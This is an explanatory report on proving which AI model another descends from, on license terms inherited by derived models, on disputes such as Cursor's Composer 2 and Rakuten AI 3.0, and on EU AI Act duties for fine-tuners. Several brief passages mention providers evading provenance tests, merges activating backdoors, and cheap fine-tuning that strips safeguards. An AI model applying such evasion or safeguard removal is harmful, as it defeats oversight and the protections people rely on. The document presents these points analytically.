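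The suspect must agree with the claimed parent significantly more than with every control. The tester sorts the p-values from these comparisons and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With five controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This limits the risk of wrongly concluding that the suspect agrees with the claimed parent more than with any control, but two independent models could still agree for some other reason, such as similar training data.

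Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face, treating every pretrained model in each collection as a possible parent. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
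|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more true parents, but it also makes small, coincidental resemblances statistically significant, so precision falls. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, many of which had specialties such as medicine or programming. A general-purpose control sets too low a baseline for a programming model, because any two programming models will produce a lot of the same code. If a control is an undisclosed descendant of the claimed parent, it sets the baseline too high and hides a real relationship.

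Anyone who can query all the models can run this test, and the developer needs no training records. Nikolić and colleagues found the test about as accurate with 500 prompts as with 3,000 when they chose prompts on which the possible parents and controls disagree. However, the formal error limit does not hold for prompts chosen this way.

### What a chat interface does to the test

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, repeated the test on the collection of larger models and got similar results, with 97% precision and 89% recall. But *Stemma* found that the test was barely better than guessing under more realistic conditions, with an AUC of 0.556 when the researchers queried each model the way its developer recommends. The AUC rose to 0.988 when they gave every model the raw text with no chat template.

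A chat template presents the unfinished sentence as a message from a user, so the model may reply to it instead of continuing it. A commercial service normally applies its own template and system prompt, which the tester can't remove, so the provider can defeat the test unintentionally.

*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for differences in wording. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 to which the original model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. The tester asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gave the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10.

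Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 88% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 19% for the next-token test. It did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a separate test that varied system prompts, decoding settings and access to retrieved documents. Selecting the questions requires the original model's output probabilities, but the suspected derivative only needs to return text.

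The related models in this benchmark included quantized, merged and distilled ones. A match does not prove that weights were copied, because a model distilled from another model's answers may also learn its mistakes. Neither study tested a provider that deliberately evades detection, for example by recognizing the exam questions and changing its answers. Keeping the questions private would make such evasion harder.

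Ancestry also becomes harder to detect with each generation. Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their grandparents less than their parents, and that next-token agreement fades faster than similarity in the output's meaning. False matches add up when the list of candidates is long, as they do when someone searches a whole hub with a weight-based test.

Their remedy is to test the candidates together, repeatedly removing the one most similar to the suspect until none of the rest stands out. When 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the method found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates most similar to the suspect. Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a derivative, but the p-value could also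 be high because the real parent was missing from the list.

### The order of the training data

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can run a much stronger test. Language models remember text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early, and a derived model inherits this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) named the effect after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.

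The developer samples passages from its training data and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. It then computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training run. If the suspect model descends from the developer's model, later passages should tend to have higher probabilities.

The p-value is exact because the developer shuffled the data. If the sample has five passages, for example, they could have appeared in 5! = 120 equally likely orders. If the suspect has no connection with the training run, its probabilities contain no information about the shuffled order, so they will match it perfectly with probability 1/120. This holds even if the suspect trained on the same passages in an order of its own. Similar training data, which can mislead the next-token test, therefore cannot increase the false alarm rate here.

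The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, a correlation of r is about r√n standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 passages is one standard deviation from zero, which could easily occur by chance. With a million passages, it is ten standard deviations from zero, for a p-value of around 10⁻²³. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, which adds noise. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

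Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models, whose training order is public. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest Pythia results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. Their prediction error on the original training data was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their parents. The test also exposed an error in the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says that the model's training data had duplicates removed. The model's probabilities match the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

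Long further training weakens the signal but may not erase it. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the period whose data order the researchers tested. They still got a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but had to query 256 million tokens, compared with 5 million for the ordinary OLMo fine-tunes.

The developer must have shuffled the training data and saved the order, because no one can run the test without knowing it. An outside examiner needs at least part of that record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The examiner also needs proof that the record predates the dispute, because a dishonest accuser could query the suspect model and then make up an order that fits the results.

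If a provider hides its probabilities, the tester can still estimate them from the tokens the model returns, but the test becomes more expensive. The 41 derivatives had gone through fine-tuning, preference training or weight averaging, so the results do not show how quantization or distillation would affect the test. Quantization's rounding errors are unrelated to training order, so they should weaken a real correlation without creating a false one. A distilled student might pick up some of the pattern from its teacher. A low p-value would then be correct, because the student does depend on the developer's training run, but it would not prove that anyone copied weights. The same is true of a model that someone trains from new random weights on the same data in the same published order.

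Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text alone, such as posts on a social media account. One method counts the eight-token phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. With text from an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 for 640,000 tokens and 0.025 for 1.28 million, so this method cannot identify the source of a single post. The other method reruns the last part of the developer's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely. In tests on very small models, this method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as was used in pretraining.

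### Rebuilding a tree from training examples

Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction of descent within a family of fine-tunes from how well each model predicts the examples used in each round of fine-tuning. A child should predict the examples it was fine-tuned on better than its parent does, and should keep most of the parent's improvement on earlier tasks. Neither agreement nor training order shows the direction of descent.

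For a possible parent f and child m, the method computes one number per task:

δ = average log-probability of the task's examples under m − the same average under f

If f is the true parent, exactly one task should have a large positive δ and the rest should be near zero. The score is the largest δ minus a penalty, which is the greater of the second-largest δ and the absolute value of the lowest δ.

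Suppose one developer fine-tunes Tamarack-Law on translation and another on writing summaries. Assume every round of fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of its own examples by 0.5 and leaves the other tasks unchanged. The table shows the search for the translation model's parent.

| Possible parent | δ, legal questions | δ, translation | δ, summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
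| Tamarack-Law | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summary model | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Tamarack-Law has the best score. If the translation model is instead treated as the possible parent of Tamarack-Law, the score is −0.5. The full method, TRACE-Edge, computes the score for every ordered pair and finds the tree with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE-Edge on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had trained themselves. It identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with about 17% for random guesses in a seven-model tree. A tree built from next-token disagreement is a fairer comparison, and it got 62% right when the researchers supplied the root. A simpler version of their method, TRACE-Set, reached 84%, but it needs a threshold that they chose using other trees with known ancestry.

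These results depend on having the actual training examples. With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge fell to 56%, TRACE-Set to 50% and the next-token tree to 51%. On trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge got 23%, worse than the 33% from calling every model a child of the root.

The method suits a company that has paid a contractor for several rounds of fine-tuning and wants to check which model each delivery came from. The company must have kept about 100 training examples per task, and every model's interface must return the probabilities of text that the company supplies. A provider can block the method by withholding those probabilities. The main version also assumes that the root is known, that no model is missing and that each step adds one task. A quantized copy adds no task, so its δ values relative to its parent would all be near zero and the parent would not stand out.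 Merges don't fit into the tree, and neither do students distilled from another family.

### Maps of many models

Other methods arrange large collections of models by the similarity of their outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) used a distance measure from population genetics to draw trees of 111 open and 45 closed models. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave 305 models 600 prompts each, converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compressed these into a short vector for each model. A classifier based on the vectors separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM. But each test set had only about 33 pairs, and the unrelated pairs were chosen at random, which makes them easier to recognize than pairs of close competitors. In the retest by Qiu and colleagues, LLM DNA had 91% precision and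 95% recall.

Anyone with query access can make such a map without the developer's records, and it can suggest where to look for a model's ancestor. The model cards for Vicuna 7B version 1.1 and Orca 2 13B, for example, list both as fine-tunes of Llama without specifying the version. Wu and colleagues found Vicuna among the raw pretrained Llama models and Orca 2 among the chat versions, which suggests the kind of model each was fine-tuned from. The trees are much weaker evidence of ancestry. The algorithm that draws them connects every model it receives, including independent ones, and PhyloLM's trees place all models at the tips, so none appears as another's parent. Distillation would probably bring a student closer to its teacher on these maps, and a provider's system prompt could shift a model's position.

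### What the legal publisher could prove

If the online assistant agrees with Tamarack-Law more than with unrelated models, the publisher has evidence only that the assistant belongs to the Tamarack family. To show that it came from Tamarack-Law, the publisher should include Tamarack and its other fine-tunes among the controls.

Using Tamarack's training order would have the same limitation, since all of Tamarack's descendants inherit the pattern. The publisher would instead need the shuffled order of its own fine-tuning data. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method applies to any stage of training in which the developer shuffled the data, but a fine-tuning set may be too small to detect a weak correlation. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance, while 0.05 would give a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

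The publisher could also have planted a signature before releasing the model. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, edit a model so that its answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible options, spell out the owner's name in a secret code. The code is redundant enough to recover the name even if a third of its 24 blocks are wrong. In three models, the signature survived every fine-tune, merge, pruning and quantization they tried, whereas an older kind of signature vanished from Qwen3-8B after each of these changes. The owner has to register the secret code with a timestamp before release. Otherwise, anyone could query a model first and then invent a code in which its answers spell their own name.

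## License terms that pass to derived models

If the legal publisher could prove that the online assistant descends from Tamarack-Law, what the other company owes it would depend mainly on the license under which the publisher released the model. A license is a copyright owner's permission to use, change or share a work, usually on certain conditions. Without one, copyright law reserves those rights to the owner, so being able to download a model doesn't necessarily give someone the right to build on it.

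### What a license can require

The MIT license, one of the most common on Hugging Face, requires only that anyone who passes on the work, or a substantial part of it, include the copyright notice and the license text. Apache 2.0, another common choice, also requires distributors to mark the files they changed and to pass on the contents of the NOTICE file, if there is one. Both are permissive licenses, which allow any use, including commercial use, and let people release their own changes under other terms.

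Some licenses restrict how people may use a model and require each distributor to pass those terms on. Google's Gemma license, which Laufer and colleagues quote, prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who distributes a derived model to give recipients a copy of the agreement. DeepSeek's own license agreement, recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of license texts, requires distributors of derived models to include its use restrictions in their own licenses as an enforceable provision. A restriction can therefore apply to someone who uses a model five generations removed from DeepSeek's and has never dealt with the company.

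Since version 3.1, Meta's Llama license has also required anyone who distributes a derived model to put "Llama" at the start of its name and display "Built with Llama" on a related page. The naming rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so it can apply to a student model that contains none of Llama's weights.

Other terms apply only to products or companies above a certain size. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes two examples from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The July 2025 license for Kimi K2 was the MIT license with one added paragraph about large commercial products. The July 2026 license for Kimi K3 is no longer labeled a modified MIT license, and it requires some companies to negotiate.

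| License | Who has extra duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, since version 3.1 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Get a separate license from Meta |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently in the interface |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

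The two Kimi thresholds affect different companies. A hosting company that earns $3 million a month has no extra obligation under the K2 paragraph, but it needs an agreement for K3 because it earns $36 million a year. A chat app that earns $30 million a month and doesn't sell access to models must display the K2 name, but the K3 clause doesn't apply to it. Both clauses cover derivative works, so a company can't avoid them by fine-tuning the model first.

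### A merge of parents with different terms

Suppose the company behind Tamarack released it under Apache 2.0. The legal publisher released Tamarack-Law under its own license, which bans use for surveillance and requires distributors to pass the ban on. The anonymous user released Tamarack-Chat under a Creative Commons license that requires credit and forbids commercial use.

Tamarack-Counsel contains material from all three models, so the hobbyist has to meet every condition in their licenses. The merge must come with the Apache license and any notices, the surveillance ban, a credit to the anonymous user and the ban on commercial use. The hobbyist can't relabel it "MIT", because that license would grant rights the hobbyist doesn't have. The person who uploads the 4-bit copy has the same duties.

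The law office is a business, so using the file for client work would break Tamarack-Chat's license terms, even though the other two licenses allow it. If the page for the 4-bit copy lists only "Apache-2.0", the office has no reason to suspect this restriction.

Some terms can't be combined. If the anonymous user had chosen a share-alike license, which requires derived works to keep the same terms and forbids extra restrictions, the hobbyist would have to include the surveillance ban to comply with one parent's license and omit it to comply with the other's. The hobbyist could then lawfully publish the merge only with permission from one of the two owners. Two licenses that each require a different word at the start of the model's name would conflict in the same way.

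Creative Commons licenses are irrevocable, so deleting Tamarack-Chat does not withdraw the permission, but the hobbyist may no longer be able to prove what the terms were. A saved copy of the license, with the date and a hash of the weights it came with, would help.

### What the law has not settled

This example assumes that the licenses bind everyone who receives the weights. That depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which courts do not appear to have settled. Copyright protects human expression. Developers choose the design, data and settings, but training software computes the individual weights. A court could decide either way on whether the process involves enough human choice to protect the result.

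Whether copyright protects model weights matters most for people who get them several steps removed from the original release. If it does, anyone who copies the weights outside the license infringes, even if they never saw the license. If it doesn't, the license is only a contract, which normally binds only those who accept it. Someone who downloads a re-upload from a third party may have accepted nothing. Clauses like DeepSeek's are meant to solve this by requiring every distributor to impose the terms on the next recipient, but they fail as soon as one distributor leaves the terms out.

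Courts have enforced licenses for ordinary software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and the 2024 French appeal *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange*, in which the court awarded substantial damages. Both cases concerned human-written code. For AI models, the paper also cites Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in developers' terms of use are legally fragile.

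It is also unclear what counts as a derived work. A full fine-tune is the easiest case, since nearly all of its content comes from the parent. A LoRA adapter distributed on its own contains a weight change but none of the parent's weights. A merge might take 5% from one parent, and it is hard to say whether that is a "substantial portion" under the MIT license. A license can define derivatives broadly enough to cover all of these, as Meta's naming rule does for models trained on outputs, but that definition does not extend copyright.

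The link from a dataset to a model is even weaker. In the United States, developers often argue that training is fair use, which needs no license. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the court rejected that defense, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the court accepted it on the evidence presented. If training on a dataset is fair use, the dataset's license may not limit the model at all.

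### How licenses change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that the child listed a different license from its parent in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The changes tended to go in one direction, mostly from company licenses and licenses with use restrictions toward permissive and share-alike ones. The researchers put the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fit the changes, and 84% of changes followed that order. Gemma's license came first, and when children of Gemma models changed license, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

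Giving a derived model a different license label doesn't always breach the original license. A model derived from an MIT model may carry almost any license, provided the MIT notice stays. Relabeling a Gemma derivative as MIT is much harder to justify, because the MIT license contains none of Gemma's restrictions. Even then, an uploader could use the "MIT" tag to describe their own changes and include the Gemma agreement among the files. The study compared labels, so it can't show how many of the 48,000 changes broke a license. It suggests that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

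### Labels without license texts

Jewitt and colleagues linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 124,278 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, all three were labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The researchers then searched the files of every dataset, model and application in those chains for the license text and for a copyright notice naming an owner.

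| Found in the files | 1,015 datasets | 4,077 models | 16,408 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full license text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Of the models, 95.8% had a permissive label but no license text. Large organizations did no better than hobbyists: only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers had both items. The search relied on file names and would have missed some texts in unusual places, but its coverage was 93.6% when checked against complete scans, so missed texts can't explain the gap.

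The hubs' design probably explains much of it. GitHub projects usually include a LICENSE file, while Hugging Face users tend to enter the license as metadata on the model card.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and argue that the missing text leaves users' rights uncertain. The risk seems smaller when the model's owner left the text out. An owner who tags a model "Apache-2.0" has clearly signaled permission, and would have trouble suing someone for dropping a notice that never existed. The risk is greater when the uploader isn't the owner, because the uploader may be using the label to promise rights they never had. When the text is missing, the next person is also more likely to pass none on.

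The audit also checked whether applications repeated the notices of the models they used, starting from the few models that had both a license text and a copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from these models to applications, only 121, or 5.75%, led to an application that repeated the model's notice. Counting the rest as breaches would overstate the number, because the researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model by name, and such code usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. A developer who publishes the code without the weights may not be distributing the model, so the duty to include its notice might not apply. The duty is much clearer for someone who uploads a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, but the audit did not measure whether those uploads keep the notice.

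### Restrictions that disappear from the labels

In July 2026 much the same team asked whether the type of license stays the same through the whole chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains and sorted their licenses into seven categories by the duties they impose. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared license. A few popular datasets account for much of this. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled images with no declared license, led to 208 models with a definite license, and its models led to 1,709 applications.

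That 62.3% may be too high, because the study counted the label "other" as no license. Publishers use "other" for custom terms, so a model with a custom license could count as having none.

Among the 87,639 chains with a known license at every step, 37.5% lost a license category. Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category that imposes stronger duties survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. Licenses written for machine learning, such as Llama's, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known license that used StarCoder, a programming model whose license bans certain uses, 314 did not keep its license category.

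The 95.1% does not show that developers respect permissive licenses. If every developer ignored the terms of the data and models they used, and 95% chose MIT or Apache out of habit, permissive licenses would still appear to survive 95% of the time and other licenses would almost vanish. The earlier audit suggests something like this happens, since the notices permissive licenses require rarely survive.

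Not every lost label means a violation. A developer can license an application's code under MIT while the model it loads keeps its own terms, and a dataset's license may not bind a model trained on it. But someone who reads only the application's label won't learn about the model's restrictions. In one of the study's examples, an application with no declared license uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, an Upstage model whose license forbids commercial use.

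Both audits depend on declared training data, which only 7.1% of Hugging Face models have. They also cover only popular models and applications, and nobody knows whether the rest do better or worse.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In two cases from March 2026, a company built on another's model without saying so. On March 19, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. In its launch post, Cursor credited the model's gains to continued pretraining but didn't name the base model.

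Users soon found an identifier, which Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese commentary on countries and companies that build on Chinese models, gives as `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. It appears to stand for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked the company to confirm this, quoted the K2.5 license and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. That license has the same display clause as K2's, with the newer model's name.

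eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the base model within days. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the original post. Moonshot supported Cursor and said that Cursor had used Kimi through the model-hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

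Robinson's figure doesn't change whether the display clause applies, because the clause covers any derivative work and sets no minimum share of computation. Cursor also exceeded the revenue threshold. It had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, which is more than $80 million a month. Under the public license alone, Cursor would have had to display the name.

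The partnership could change that, since an owner can offer a customer different terms from the public ones. The terms of this deal aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived the display clause. Moonshot, the party entitled to complain, congratulated Cursor instead. The omission still mattered to Cursor's customers, who couldn't have checked the model's lineage themselves because they had access to it only through a service.

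### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

Two days before Cursor's launch, the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government program had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten said in the press release that it had built the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and offered it under Apache 2.0.

Within a day, developers noticed that the model's configuration file gave its type as `deepseek_v3`, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The file also listed 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek V3. As in the Solar dispute, a shared design does not prove shared weights. But in its release, Rakuten describes the model as fine-tuned and names no earlier Rakuten model of that size.

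King of Computer Media and Huxiu both report that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT license file before uploading the model, substituted Apache 2.0, and added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright only after public criticism. Rakuten's press release and model card both give the license as Apache 2.0, and neither names DeepSeek. Neither mentions a removed license file or a later notice, so those two details come only from the press reports. *日本とASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型AI協力の枠組み* (磯野 and 熊谷, 2026), a Japanese policy brief from April, is more cautious, saying that Rakuten may have used a Chinese model, according to press reports, and that the lack of transparency had drawn criticism.

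If DeepSeek's license was MIT, Rakuten could license its own changes under Apache 2.0 but had to keep DeepSeek's notice. A NOTICE file that only acknowledges DeepSeek's copyright would not fully meet this requirement, because the MIT license also requires its permission text to be included.

Rakuten's duties also depend on which version of V3 it used. DeepSeek (2024) released the original in December 2024 under a separate model license that requires distributors to pass on its use restrictions. It released the improved version in March 2025 under the MIT license (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025). If Rakuten started from the original, releasing its model under plain Apache 2.0 terms would violate DeepSeek's license even with a complete copyright notice, because those terms contain no use restrictions. The two versions share a design, so the configuration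 file doesn't show which one Rakuten used. All three sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough storage could measure which version is closer to Rakuten's model.

Companies still leave out the names of their base models. In September 2026 HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, presented its M3 as a "100% Saudi Model", according to Huxiu. After readers noticed that it had exactly as many parameters as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, the person who had announced it confirmed that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's model. Singapore's national AI program, by contrast, released a model whose name, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, starts with that of its Alibaba base model.

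## When regulation treats a fine-tuner as a model provider

Someone who builds on another developer's model may also have legal duties that no license mentions. The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider.

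The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for when a fine-tuner counts as a model provider. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The one-third test

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is outside the rules, however much training it had.

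Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (number of operations) used to train the original model.

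For many large language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. A company that fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens uses 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 5,000 times less than the threshold. To become a provider, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

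For a modifier who doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The 8-billion-weight model would reach the lower figure after about 700 billion tokens of further training. For that model, the fallback is a seventh of the threshold that applies when the compute is known, because it is set as if the original had only just qualified as general-purpose.

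Few modifications come close to any of these figures. Composer 2 probably does, since Cursor says that only a quarter of the total compute went into the base model, so the later training used three times as much. The guidelines don't discuss modifications that take a smaller model over the 10²³ mark. Training Llama 2 7B, for example, took only about 8.4 × 10²² operations, so training it on another 400 billion tokens would be enough to cross that mark.

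### What a compute threshold misses

Averaging two models with 8 billion weights each takes about 16 billion operations, one addition and one multiplication per weight. The small fine-tune above took 3 billion times as many. Averaging isn't training in the ordinary sense, but the merged model can still lose its parents' safety training or activate a backdoor that neither parent showed.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards is also cheap. In a joint report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost for one leading open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor, $5,000 buys 2,000 hours. Under the Commission's assumptions about the processor's speed, that is about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/67 of the threshold for the 8-billion-weight model.

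The Commission could argue that such a fine-tune significantly changes a model's systemic risk and that the one-third threshold is only indicative. This would be a hard case to make, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions for the 10²³ threshold but mention none for the one-third threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer still. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

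There are good reasons for a high compute threshold. Hugging Face has at least 191,000 declared links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child, and a lower threshold could require many small developers to write copyright policies and data summaries. Compute is also easier to estimate than a change in capabilities, although the Commission admits that it is an imperfect proxy. For the most advanced models, the original provider is still responsible for some of the risk from modifications below the threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards. Nobody has that duty for an ordinary 8-billion-weight model.

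### Counting merges and chains

The guidelines cover how to count the compute behind a merge only in their explanation of how to tell whether a model has passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. There, a provider who combines weights must include the compute used to train them. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and two fine-tunes of it took 10²³ each. Their merge totals 9.2 × 10²⁴ if the shared pretraining counts once and 1.82 × 10²⁵ if it counts twice, and only the second total passes the threshold. The guidelines don't specify which count to use, though counting once makes more sense because the pretraining happened only once.

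If the same rule applied to the one-third test, averaging a model with a sibling would count as adding at least as much compute as the base model had. Nearly every hobbyist who merged two general-purpose models would then become a provider. The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify as providers, so it is very unlikely to have intended this.

No explicit rule covers a series of changes by different people either. Further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, but training by someone else is a separate modification. For example, four unconnected companies could in turn each train the 8-billion-weight model on another 3.75 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10²³ operations each time.

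| Company | Its training as a share of all earlier training | All modifications so far as a share of the base model's training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 17% | 75% |
| Fourth | 14% | 100% |

If each company compares its own work with the model it received, none of them becomes a provider, even though the last model has had as much further training as its base had pretraining. If the modifications add up, the second company becomes a provider even though it did the same as the first. The first reading fits the text better, because the test compares a single modification with the original model. Adding up the modifications would close the gap, but every company would have to know how much compute its predecessors used, and three-quarters of the repositories on Hugging Face don't name a parent model.

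### What a modifier then has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider doesn't have to document the whole model. The table shows the main duties and whether the Act waives them for open-source models.

| Duty | What a modifier has to cover | Waived for open source? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for regulators on request | The modification | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into their products | The modification | Yes |
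| Policy for complying with copyright law | Data used in the modification | No |
| Public summary of the training content | Data used in the modification | No |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Same as for any provider | Yes |

None of these waivers applies to systemic-risk models. Someone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification.

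To count as open source, a model needs a license that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and its weights, design and instructions for use must be public. The provider can't charge for access. A license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or, like Llama's, requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission. Tamarack-Counsel wouldn't qualify either, because it inherits the ban on commercial use from Tamarack-Chat. The legal publisher's ban on surveillance might be acceptable, since the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

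A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

In the Tamarack family, only the company that pretrained the base model is likely to be a provider. Under the Act, the law office might get documentation of Tamarack from that company, but it has no right to documentation from the people who made the fine-tune, the adapter, the merge or the 4-bit copy.

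### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

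The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In it, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concludes that the office now expects providers to have checked which rules apply to them and drafted their documentation. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. No action against a fine-tuner appears to be public so far.

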